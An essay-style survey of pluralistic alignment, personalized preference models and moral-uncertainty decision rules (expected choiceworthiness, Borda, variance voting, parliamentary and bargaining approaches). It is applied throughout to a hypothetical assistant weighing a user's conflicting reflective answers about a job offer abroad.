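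Suppose the career answer and the family answer are equally likely. The career answer gives +2 to taking the job, +2 to renting a flat near the office and −2 to booking monthly flights home. The family answer gives the opposite scores. Each option has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so all three look alike if their distributions are kept separately. But taking the job and renting the flat scores +4 in total on the career answer and −4 on the family answer, while taking the job and booking the flights scores 0 on both. An assistant that kept only the variances couldn't tell which pair was riskier.

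## Can methods built for disagreement between people handle one person's uncertainty?

*Pluralistic alignment* is work on making AI systems serve people whose values differ. Mara's possible answers differ much as three strangers' opinions might, so her assistant could try using the same methods. These methods help estimate and describe her range of answers, but they are a poor guide to what the assistant should do given that range.

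*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three aims for such systems. An *Overton* pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as some population does.

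*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want no change. An Overton model would explain all three views. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first would answer from that standpoint. A distributional model would give the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

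### Laying out Mara's answers

The Overton aim transfers best. The assistant can tell Mara that she might take the job for her career, stay to be near her family, or decide that she can't leave her father. That leaves the choice with her, and she may recognise a reason she hadn't put into words.

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if many people would agree with it. For one person, a sensible substitute would be to count any answer she has a real chance of reaching by a procedure she accepts. Sorensen and colleagues also warn about false balance, and suggest showing how much support each answer has. If the assistant gives Mara's answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, listing them as equals would mislead her. But telling her she will probably want to go could push her towards going.

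The list is also harder to check. Wu and Bodhwani separate *coverage*, the share of people's actual views that a model lists, from *validity*, the share of the listed views that people actually hold. If Mara has three reflective answers and the assistant lists five, two of which are hers, coverage is 2/3 and validity is 2/5. Researchers can survey a city to find out which views belong on the list, but the assistant has only its own estimate of Mara's answers. Even with a perfect list, the assistant wouldn't know whether to reply if the offer expired while she was on a plane.

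### Letting her pick a standpoint

Mara could ask for a draft reply that puts her family first and another that puts her career first. Seeing what each standpoint commits her to may help her choose, and the assistant can proceed once she has. But most of her uncertainty is about which standpoint to choose, and her choice tonight may depend on who phoned her.

The assistant might also adopt the standpoint badly. Suppose a family-minded Mara would turn down the job 70% of the time, and a simulation without instructions turns it down 50% of the time. When told to put family first, the simulation turns it down 95% of the time. The instruction made the simulation less accurate, increasing its error from 20 points to 25. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing for this by comparing a model with independent evidence about the people it is supposed to represent. Sorensen and colleagues make the related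 point that broad labels can oversimplify the people they describe, as "family-minded" would if it led the assistant to overlook that Mara also likes her work.

### Acting in proportion

Matching a distribution is the right aim for simulating Mara's reflection, because the simulations should give each answer about as often as she would reach it. The usual training of chatbots seems to make this harder. The thesis *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* found that training models to follow instructions made them worse at steering and at matching distributions. Spectrum Tuning, a method that draws on more than 40 datasets, improved both.

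Getting the overall proportions right isn't enough, though. Suppose Mara would want to go 80% of the time after calling her former colleague and 20% of the time after calling her sister, and she is equally likely to call either. A simulation that swapped these figures would still get the overall 50% right. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about two groups in a population.

Matching the distribution is a mistake when choosing how to act, for the same reason that a predictor does best by always giving a person's usual answer. If there is a 60% chance that Mara will want to go, an assistant that accepts the job with 60% probability is right 52% of the time, while one that always follows the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. Unlike the job abroad, her free evenings can be divided, and a 60:40 split between work and family might suit her well, but that would be because she likes the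 mixture.

### Do possible answers have claims?

Suppose Fred's helper is 70% sure that the diamond is in box B. It would be silly to give Fred box A 30% of the time out of fairness to the other possibility. The two possibilities are rival accounts of where one diamond is, and the helper should act on the more likely one. If Fred and his sister both had a claim to the diamond, tossing a coin might well be fair, because someone who always lost out would have a complaint.

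Mara's reflective answers are also rival accounts, in this case of what one person wants. If the assistant turns down the job and she would have wanted it, she can complain about a bad guess, but there is no second, career-minded Mara to complain of unequal treatment. John Rawls objected to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) because it treats a society like a single person, who can reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later. His objection doesn't apply here because the loss and the gain both fall on Mara, whereas in a society they may fall on different people.

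This removes some of the usual reasons for fairness rules. One argument for Borda counts was that they stop anyone from dominating the result by having extreme preferences. But if one of Mara's answers involves much higher stakes for her than the others, that is a good reason to give it more weight.

People are also easier to count than answers. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one in two increases its influence. If the assistant gives each of Mara's three answers a third of the weight, staying gets two thirds. If it treats family and duty to her father as one answer, staying gets half, although nothing about Mara has changed.

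The contrast is less clear if Mara is divided now. Her ambition and her attachment to her father both exist today, and neither is just a guess about her. An assistant that followed a 55% preference for her career in each of 200 decisions would never act on her attachment to her father. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people, which suggests that an older Mara has something like a claim of her own. And if much of the spread in the answers is irreducible, there may be no single fact about what she would want on reflection for them to be rival accounts of.

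These are good reasons to leave room for both sides of Mara, but they don't show that each side has a claim. A life with no time for her family would probably be bad for Mara, which is reason enough to avoid it. If every standpoint deserved a share, so would any spite that she wishes she didn't feel. If only the standpoints she endorses count, then her endorsement is what matters. Parfit's point is harder to answer, although whichever life she chooses, only one older Mara will live it. Where no answer is correct, a compromise may be as good as any other choice, but the assistant wouldn't wrong anyone by choosing differently.

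Mara's father, however, is a separate person and does have a claim. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls people like him *indirect stakeholders*, because they don't use the system but are affected by it. Fairness between people therefore still matters, and giving the duty answer a 10% probability doesn't settle how much she owes him.

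Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object that a population's recorded opinions partly reflect who has had the power to speak, so copying them can preserve old exclusions. This concern may also apply to one person. If Mara's family had spent years talking her out of her ambitions, her emails might barely mention them, and an assistant that learned from those emails would underestimate how much she might want the job.

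### Training a model to cover several views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give several perspectives even when nobody asks for them. They started with a dataset of 218,000 social situations, each with several perspectives written by a language model and reviewed by people. They then removed near-duplicates and added perspectives so that each situation had at least five.

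In training, the model writes several responses to a situation, a formula scores each one, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that score above the group's average. A response gets up to 1.5 points for coverage, which is the share of the reference perspectives it matches. It gets up to 0.3 for uniqueness, which is the share of its own perspectives that aren't repeats, and up to 0.2 for correct format. For example, a response that matches three of the five references and offers four perspectives, two of them nearly the same, has a coverage of 0.6 and a uniqueness of 0.75.

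A smaller language model matches perspectives by comparing their meanings. Fu and colleagues accepted a match only if each perspective was the other's closest match, and they used each reference only once. When they dropped this rule and didn't adapt the smaller model to the task, the trained system's score on situations with five references fell from 54.6 to 30.1.

The table shows how strongly responses implied the reference perspectives, scored from 0 to 100, and how often the score was above 33.

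| Model | Average score | Above 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for several perspectives | 27.2 | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained for coverage and not asked | 46.7 | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage and not asked | 47.2 | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 52.4% |

The trained models did better here than the far larger GPT-5.4. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, at 0.441 to 0.428 for the trained Qwen3-8B, so some of the trained models' advantage probably came from learning the style of the reference lists. Without the reward for uniqueness, the model learned to raise its coverage by writing longer and longer responses.

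A model trained like this could remind Mara of considerations she has missed. But the references are perspectives that anyone might take, and a language model wrote them, so high coverage doesn't mean the model has found the answers Mara would reach. Developers could replace the references with answers from her simulated reflections, but they should then change how they measure coverage. Counting each perspective equally protects minorities in a population. If Mara's answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a response that includes the two most likely covers 67% by number and 90% by probability. The second figure seems more useful for her, unless leaving out the third answer could lead to a terrible mistake.

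### Models that infer a user's hidden type

Other researchers try to learn what each user is like. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) proposed a reward model that uses each user's choices between responses to infer a probability distribution over a hidden variable for that user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when there are few choices to learn from, such a model can ignore the hidden variable and score responses the same way for every user. They added imaginary users with reversed preferences to the training, which made the variable harder to ignore.

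Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each user as a bell curve in a space of possible preferences. Several other curves in the same space represent preference styles that many users share, each with its own scoring function. The closer a user's curve is to a style's curve, the more weight that style gets in the user's scores.

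Suppose Mara gets a weight of 0.7 on a career style that scores accepting 2 points above declining, and 0.3 on a family style that scores it 2 points below. The average lead is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.8, which the Bradley-Terry formula would turn into a 69% chance that she prefers accepting. The variance between the styles is 3.36, and Lee and colleagues use it to shrink the lead:

0.8 / √(1 + π × 3.36 / 8) ≈ 0.53.

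That gives a more cautious 63%.

On a dataset of simulated users with very diverse preferences, the method was 95.3% accurate, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary reward model. On two datasets of real people's choices, it was about 62% or 63% accurate, compared with 60% or 61% for the ordinary model. Calibration improved more than accuracy did. On PRISM, one of the real datasets, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

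The width of a user's curve doesn't show whether the user's choices conflict. Each choice produces its own curve, and the model combines them by adding their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. Two choices with a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, whether both point to career or one points to career and the other to family. In the second case, Mara's curve is centered halfway between the two but is no wider. In Lee and colleagues' examples, a user with three consistent choices had an uncertainty of 0.75, and one with ten choices spread over five styles had 0.56. An assistant that saw only these numbers couldn't tell which user needed more questions and which was torn.

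The weights are ambiguous in a similar way. A weight of 0.7 on career could mean either that Mara certainly cares about both things, in a 70:30 ratio, or that there is a 70% chance she is career-minded. In the first case the lead of 0.8 doesn't need to be shrunk, but the calculation is the same for both.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAPE. One version assumes that each user belongs to one of several types. Suppose Mara is equally likely to be career-first or family-first, and the assistant learns that she once refused a promotion that involved travel. If 60% of family-first people would do that and 20% of career-first people would, the chance that she is family-first rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. This method suits ordinary uncertainty, where one type is right and we don't know which. But if Mara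 is really a mixture of types, more evidence will usually push the probability towards whichever single type fits her least badly.

### When the group stands in for the person

All these methods use patterns from other people to fill gaps in the information about a user, which often works. CAPE's simulated users wanted answers in different styles, for example with more detail or more humour. Assuming that everyone had the average user's preferences achieved 72% to 82% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of each user, and CAPE achieved 77% to 87% after five questions. But an average is a much better guide to how long Mara likes her answers than to whether she should leave her father.

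In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models only demographic details, such as age, education and occupation, about 1,000 people from the World Values Survey. They then asked the models to answer 55 questions as each person. These profiles raised the correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and people's real answers from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of people, the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of that person's demographic group. The same comparison between people and other members of their group gave about 50%.

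Some of this is to be expected even from good guesses. If you know only someone's group, the group's middle answer is a sensible guess, though it will be more typical than most members' own answers. It is a mistake to treat that guess as knowledge of the person and forget how much the group varies.

Replacing the profile with a conversation made GPT-5.1's answers less stereotyped, lowering its figure from 80.8% to 32.4%, but their correlation with people's real answers also fell, to 0.539 or 0.574 depending on the topic. Another model had written the conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained little real information about the individuals. In 80 real conversations, three of the four models tested also moved away from the group's typical answers, but that test couldn't show whether they had moved towards the person's own.

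More information about someone doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model people's answers to over 500 questions, then compared its predictions with what the same people did in 19 new studies. The accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 from demographics alone and 0.629 from random answers. The correlation between predictions and people's answers improved more, from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197. A model can get better at ranking people without predicting their answers more accurately. If two people answer 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 5 have the right order but are no closer than predicting 3 for both. Most of these results used GPT-4.1, which is now old. In simulations by Park and colleagues, personal details helped much more on questions about social attitudes, though not in the economic games.

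Mara can't avoid the problem by leaving out her demographics. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that language models infer users' gender and race from stereotyped cues in what they write, and that some of these guesses persist even when users have said otherwise. An assistant might therefore infer from a few recipes in her inbox that Mara is a devoted daughter, and then find that all her simulated selves want to stay.

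Mara's own past judgements are a better source than her demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained models to predict how individuals would rate pieces of text. Demographic details improved the predictions little, while people's own earlier ratings improved them by a relatively large margin. If 70% of people in Mara's position would stay, the assistant can start with a 70% chance that she will want to stay, then adjust that figure as it reads what she has written about her father, her work and the last time she moved.

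## How should an AI weigh reflective answers that conflict?

Suppose Mara's assistant has estimated a 45% chance that, on reflection, she would put her career first, a 35% chance that she would want to live near her family, and a 20% chance that she would decide she can't leave her father. Suppose too that the employer would agree to a six-month trial. The assistant can send only one reply tonight, so it needs a rule for choosing a reply based on all three answers.

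Philosophers have studied a very similar problem called *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which values or moral theory is right, rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on malaria nets. She knows exactly what the nets would achieve, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. The probability she assigns to each moral theory is her *credence* in it. An option's *choiceworthiness* under a theory is how strongly that theory favours it. Mara's reflective answers can take the place of the theories. The scores below are invented, with each answer's credence in brackets.

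| | Career (0.45) | Family (0.35) | Father (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Six-month trial | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Decline | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The scores within a column have a definite meaning. A family-minded Mara scores the trial seven tenths of the way from accepting to declining, which means she would be indifferent between the trial and a gamble with a 70% chance of declining and a 30% chance of accepting. It is much less clear whether a point in one column is worth the same as a point in another, and the rules differ mostly in how they handle that question.

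### Following the likeliest answer

The simplest rule, *favourite theory*, is to act on the answer with the highest credence. For Mara that is the career answer, so the assistant accepts the job. The assistant doesn't have to do any arithmetic or compare points across columns.

The trouble is that the result depends on how finely the assistant divides up the answers. Suppose it treats Mara putting her career first for the status (0.25) and for love of the work (0.20) as separate answers. She would take the job in either case, but the family answer, at 0.35, is now the most likely, so the assistant declines.

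Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to save the rule of following the theory you have most credence in by counting two theories as one if you are certain that they will never recommend different things. MacAskill and colleagues reply that any one theory would then have hardly any credence. Someone might be 98% sure that we should give priority to the worst off, but unsure exactly how much priority. If that view splits into 98 versions with 1% credence each, they would have to follow a rival theory with 2% under the rule.

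The *favourite option* rule avoids this by adding up the credence in the answers that rank each option first. Declining is best on the family and father answers, so it gets 0.55 however the assistant divides the career answer. But the trial gets 0 because no answer ranks it first. The rule would also give the same result if the father answer's 40 were 4,000.

### Averaging the scores

*Maximizing expected choiceworthiness* takes both credences and scores into account. The assistant multiplies each score by the credence of its answer and adds up the results for each option:

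- Accept: 0.45 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 = 4.5
- Trial: 0.45 × 8 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.20 × 10 = 8.05
- Decline: 0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 40 = 11.5

The assistant declines, mainly because of the father answer, which supplies 8 of the 11.5 points despite its low credence.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule partly with the case of Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is fine if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Another is the reverse. A third is slightly wrong either way. It seems reasonable for Susan to choose the third, even though she is certain it is not the best option. Neither of the favourite rules would allow that choice.

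They also argue that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Nobody uses one decision rule for doubts about biology and another for doubts about history, so it would be odd to need a special one for morality. The argument works well for Mara to the extent that she would reach one of the three answers and the assistant doesn't know which. It works less well to the extent that the credences reflect how much weight the assistant gives to different idealization procedures. Those weights aren't probabilities, so averaging with them is more like giving each procedure some influence over the result.

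The main objection is that the averages are meaningful only if the columns share a scale. If the assistant doubles every score in the career column, the trial wins by 11.65 to 11.5. If it multiplies them by five instead, accepting wins by 22.5 to 22.45. Any of the three options can win without any change in the credences or in how each Mara ranks her options.

### When a long shot decides everything

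Suppose the assistant finds a fourth reflective answer, with a credence of 0.02, in which Mara comes to see the job as her calling. Accepting scores 1,000 on this answer and the other options score 0. After the assistant scales down the other credences so that they all sum to 1, the average score weighted by credence is 24.4 for accepting, 11.3 for declining and 7.9 for the trial. The assistant accepts, although more than half the credence is on answers that rank accepting last.

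Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. The result may sometimes be right. If the 1,000 is accurate and on the same scale as the other scores, even a 2% chance of it should count for a lot, just as a small chance of fire justifies an alarm. But the assistant would get its scores from simulated reflections, and a language model can write 1,000 as easily as 10. A few strange runs, 2% of the total, could then decide what happens to Mara.

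Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) formally defined fanaticism in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. Roughly, a rule is fanatical at level k if, for any starting set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking regardless of the other theories. They proved that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small. In their example, a firefighting robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores two burning rooms at −1 and −2, and 1% credence in a theory of strict duties that scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are about −101 and −12, so the robot enters the second room, which only the 1% theory favors.

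A cautious rule such as *maximin* doesn't solve this problem. Maximin chooses the option with the best worst score. For Mara, that is the trial, because its lowest score is 7 and each of the others has a lowest score of 0. But maximin ignores credences, so if an answer with a credence of 0.001 gave every option a negative score, the assistant would follow that answer alone. Szabo and colleagues proved that maximin is also fanatical at every level.

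They proposed two alternatives. A *trimmed mean* drops each option's highest and lowest scores, up to a chosen share of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. With a share of 10%, the assistant drops the score of 1,000 and goes back to declining. This rule is safe from any group of answers whose total credence is no more than the share. The *highest median* rule picks the option with the highest credence-weighted median score. In Mara's original table the medians are 0 for accepting, 8 for the trial and 10 for declining, so the assistant declines. No group of answers with less than half the credence can systematically control this rule's result.

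Both alternatives achieve this by giving less weight to how much is at stake. If the assistant trims 20% instead of 10% from the original table, it removes the father answer's 40, and the trial scores highest. The one-in-five chance that Mara would never forgive herself for leaving then has no effect on the choice. With the median, raising the father answer's 40 to 40,000 would change nothing. If the career answer's credence rose from 0.45 to 0.51, the assistant would accept the job regardless of how it scored under the other answers.

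Szabo and colleagues suspect that a moderate amount of trimming is the best compromise, and note that their results also apply to a single person with several moral perspectives. For Mara's assistant, trimming may be more useful as a warning than as a rule. If dropping 2% of the simulated reflections changes the decision, the assistant should read those reflections before trusting or discarding them.

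### If only the rankings are known

Some theories rank options without saying how far apart they are. On Kant's view, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is bigger. Expected choiceworthiness can't handle such a theory, because a ranking alone doesn't provide numerical values to average.

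For these cases they recommend the *Borda rule*, which ordinary reward models end up following even though no one chose it. An option gets one point for each option below it in an answer's ranking, and the assistant weights the points by its credence in that answer and adds them up. (Their exact definition also subtracts a point for each option above, which matters only when there are ties.) Accepting gets 0.45 × 2 = 0.9. The trial comes second in every answer's ranking, so it gets 1.0. Declining gets 0.55 × 2 = 1.1, the highest score.

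Their case for the Borda rule includes the example of Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks a guilty verdict first, a retrial second and an acquittal third. She has 34% in one that ranks a retrial first, an acquittal second and a guilty verdict third, and 31% in one that ranks an acquittal first, a retrial second and a guilty verdict third. Both favourite rules recommend convicting the defendant. The Borda rule recommends the retrial, which Julia is certain is at least second best.

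Many voting theorists would instead look for an option that beats each of the others head to head. MacAskill and colleagues reject all such methods because becoming more confident in a theory can change the chosen option to one that the theory ranks lower, which never happens under the Borda rule. With a head-to-head method, an assistant that found new evidence for Mara's career answer could switch to an option that was worse for her career.

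As in reward models, though, the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the employer offers a second six-month trial, identical except for slightly lower pay. Every answer ranks it just below the first, so nobody would choose it. But with it on the list, accepting now gets 1.35 points, declining 1.65 and the better-paid trial 2.0, so the assistant switches from declining to the better-paid trial.

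### Giving each answer an equal say

*Variance voting* uses the sizes of the gaps within each column but not the overall size of the numbers. The assistant subtracts the column's mean from each score, divides by the column's standard deviation, and then averages the results using the credences:

vote for an option = sum of credence × (score − column mean) / column standard deviation.

| | Career | Family | Father | Weighted total |
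|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.93 | −1.35 | −0.98 | −0.25 |
| Six-month trial | 0.46 | 0.32 | −0.39 | 0.24 |
| Decline | −1.39 | 1.03 | 1.37 | 0.01 |

The trial wins because the father answer's 40 has shrunk to 1.37. Multiplying a whole column by a thousand would not change the result, so an answer can't gain influence just by having large numbers. The idea is that when we can't compare stakes across theories, each theory's influence should be proportional only to its credence.

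Equalizing the stakes of Mara's possible answers has a drawback when the stakes really do differ. Two answers with the same credence get the same influence, even if Mara would hardly care about the choice under one and would regret the wrong choice for life under the other. The assistant doesn't owe her possible answers equal treatment, so the only good reason to equalize their stakes is that it doesn't know how they compare.

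The result of variance voting also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the assistant adds the option of declining the offer and quitting her present job, with scores of −40, 5 and 20. This option scores lower than simply declining under every answer. But the −40 raises the standard deviation of the career scores from 4.3 to 20.3, so the career disadvantage of declining counts for proportionally less. Declining now beats the trial by 0.86 to 0.34.

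### A parliament inside one person

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Delegates represent each moral theory in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to our credence in it. They negotiate, make deals and then vote.

Newberry and Ord favour *proportional chances voting*, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A group with 20% of the delegates then has something to bargain with, because its votes can give an option a 20% chance of winning. To avoid picking an unpopular option by lottery, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate and vote as if there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins.

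Mara's parliament has 45 career delegates, 35 family delegates and 20 father delegates. If they all vote for their first choice, accepting has a 45% chance of being chosen and declining has a 55% chance. The career delegates then expect 4.5 points and the family delegates 5.5. If these two groups agree to vote for the trial instead, it has an 80% chance and declining has a 20% chance. The career delegates now expect 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points, and the family delegates expect 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6. Both groups gain, so they make the deal and the trial wins. If the delegates had known that the option with the most votes would win, the family delegates would have had no reason to compromise, and declining would have won by 55 votes to 45.

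The deal has to be binding because either side could gain by breaking it. If the family delegates kept their promise and the career delegates went back to voting for the job, the career delegates would expect 7.3 instead of 6.4. A binding deal is easy to arrange in an imaginary parliament, but an assistant that actually ran a debate among simulated Maras would have to enforce it.

Newberry and Ord think their approach matches our intuitions about compromise better than averaging does. Suppose the career and family answers were the only two, and the trial scored 4 on each. An assistant that maximized expected choiceworthiness would never choose the trial, whatever the credences and however it scaled the columns, because one of the extremes would always have a higher average. Delegates with the right credences might not choose it either, since a fair lottery between the extremes is worth 5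 to each side. If the trial scored 6 on each, the delegates would readily agree on it, but averaging would still favour an extreme unless the two answers had nearly equal weight.

The parliament's result doesn't depend on how the assistant divides up the answers, because two kinds of career delegate can vote the same way. Higher stakes don't give an answer more delegates either. But the deal lowers the expected score of Mara's father delegates from 22 to 16, and to 10 once the trial is certain. They lose to an alliance of the other two groups, even though their answer has the most at stake in the table.

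A parliament's choices can also be inconsistent from one decision to the next. If three equally likely answers rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of the delegates would choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. Newberry and Ord regard this as a serious defect, but one that is almost unavoidable if an approach is to avoid fanaticism. They cite a result by Nick Beckstead that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless about small chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or inconsistent in this way.

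### Striking a bargain

In the parliament, two groups can make a deal at the expense of the third, whereas a *bargaining* rule requires that everyone gain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should split the money in proportion to their credences. They imagine giving each theory's representative a share of the person's resources. If a choice can't be divided, each representative instead gets a lottery ticket whose chance of deciding the choice equals the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can then trade.

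In one of their examples, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You are evenly split between a view that counts the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. You can save all the giraffes, all the canaries, or 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. An even lottery between the first two options is worth 15 on the equal view and 7.5 on the other, while the mixed rescue is worth 18 and 9. The representatives of both views therefore prefer the mixed rescue to the lottery, although neither view ranks it first.

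When several deals would benefit everyone, bargaining theorists often use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, gives a version weighted by credence. It selects the option x that maximizes the product, over all the theories, of

(score of x − score of the disagreement point)^credence.

The *disagreement point* is what happens if there is no deal, which here is the lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents. Whether or not the exponents are equal, the scale of a column doesn't matter, because multiplying one column by ten multiplies the product by the same factor for every option.

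Mara's lottery is worth 4.5 on the career answer, 5.5 on the family answer and 22 on the father answer. The father representative would reject the trial alone, which is worth only 10 on that answer. But all three representatives would do better with a new lottery that gives about a 59% chance of the trial and a 41% chance of declining, worth about 4.7, 8.2 and 22.4 respectively. Greaves's formula selects this lottery, and equal exponents give nearly the same result.

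Few people would want an assistant to decide their career by lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether such lotteries are acceptable, and offer a second version in which you take the likeliest option, which for Mara is the trial. But the father representative agreed to the deal only because it included a 41% chance of declining, and this version removes that chance.

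Greaves raises several further problems. With only two options there is nothing to trade, so the bargain is always the original lottery, whatever the stakes. Under this rule, someone 90% sure that eating meat is fine and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong, should eat it with 90% probability. The formula also fails if any theory is indifferent between all the options. If there were a 1% chance that Mara wouldn't care about the job, the gain under that answer would always be zero, and so would the product for every option. The assistant could leave the indifferent answer out, but an answer on which she cared very slightly would still count in full.

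The result can also depend on which decisions the assistant considers together. In Greaves's example, where you donate matters much more under one theory, and whether you kill one person or let two die matters much more under another. If you decide both questions together, you follow each theory on the question that matters more under it. If you decide them separately, you get a separate lottery for each. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest grouping all the decisions the agent is able to make together. That is a natural limit for a person, who can't plan the rest of their life in one sitting. But an assistant might be able to plan Mara's job, holidays and visits home all at once, so the suggestion could give a different answer for the assistant than for Mara, even though both would be planning her life.

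Greaves concludes that this form of bargaining looks slightly worse than maximizing expected choiceworthiness, if anything. People who like to hedge usually want to hedge against uncertainty about facts as well as values, and averaging can accommodate them if each further improvement in an option adds less to its score. If Mara is reluctant to risk a terrible outcome, her scores could reflect that.

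### Do the answers share a scale?

The best rule depends largely on whether the assistant can compare points across columns. If it can, the case for averaging is strong, and the equal-say rules ignore useful information. If it has only rankings, the Borda rule makes sense. MacAskill and colleagues take roughly this approach, choosing the rule to suit the information available.

Critics doubt that such comparisons between moral theories are possible. The philosopher Edward Gracely, whom Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, wrote that "the differing visions of different systems cannot be directly compared". A theory that only permits or forbids acts seems to share no unit with one that only adds up happiness.

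Mara's reflective answers have much more in common, since all three Maras remember the same childhood, the same last move and the same bad winter. The assistant could ask each simulated Mara how many months like that winter she would go through to avoid the wrong decision. If the career-minded Mara said four and the one who felt bound to her father said sixteen, that would be some evidence for scores of 10 and 40. They also agree about most other things, such as her health and her friends, so the assistant could use those for comparison too.

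Even very different values seem comparable in extreme cases. MacAskill and colleagues argue that we have intuitions about how a large amount of pleasure compares with a small amount of self-realization, or the reverse, though another philosopher had offered the two as an obvious example of goods that can't be compared. Similarly, if one possible Mara would slightly prefer a larger office and another would be devastated to miss her father's last months, few people would hesitate to say that the second has more at stake.

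But reflection can also change the unit of measurement, which isn't fixed in distributional reward models either. A Mara who puts her career first may think a miserable winter is worth enduring for success, so that a month of it bothers her less than it bothers the others. Her four months would then represent smaller stakes than they appear to. Shared memories therefore help only if they mean about the same to every Mara.

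The father answer raises a different problem, because if Mara concludes that she must not leave, she may refuse any gamble that includes leaving, however small the chance. The method that gave the family answer its 7 would then give no number, and the assistant would have made up the 40.

Another approach is to ask the actual Mara how to trade the answers off. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest getting a common scale from people by asking what an agent should do when it is unsure between theories, and working backwards. Suppose only the career and father answers were possible. The assistant could ask how likely the father answer would have to be before she would want it to decline. If she names a probability p, the two sides balance at that point, so the father score for declining is

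10 × (1 − p) / p.

A threshold of 20% gives 40, as in the table. A threshold of 40% gives 15, and if the assistant scales down the whole father column to match, the trial wins by 6.8 to 6.5. The result changes at about 37%, so the assistant needs to know only whether Mara's threshold is clearly above or below that, not the precise exchange rate. Whether this is worth asking her tonight is a separate question.

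Mara's reply would express her current view of how to weigh her future views, and it could depend on who had just phoned. But it would still be her own view, whereas equalizing the columns would impose an exchange rate that nobody chose. A rough common scale seems fairly reasonable for the career and family answers, since both are about the life she would rather have, but much less so for a duty. The assistant would do better to try a range of exchange rates than to rely on one, and to treat a decision as settled only if it holds under most of them.

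### What happened when researchers built these rules into agents?

Ecoffet and Lehman ran an early test of such rules using reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error to increase a score. Their agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, with credence split between a utilitarian theory and one that counted only harms that the agent itself caused. The researchers set the theories' scores by hand.

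In one method, each theory had a fixed number of votes to use during a run and learned to cast them strategically. When the agent faced a single trolley problem, there was no benefit to saving votes, so the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row without knowing how serious the second would be, the theories saved some votes, and the stakes began to affect the decisions.

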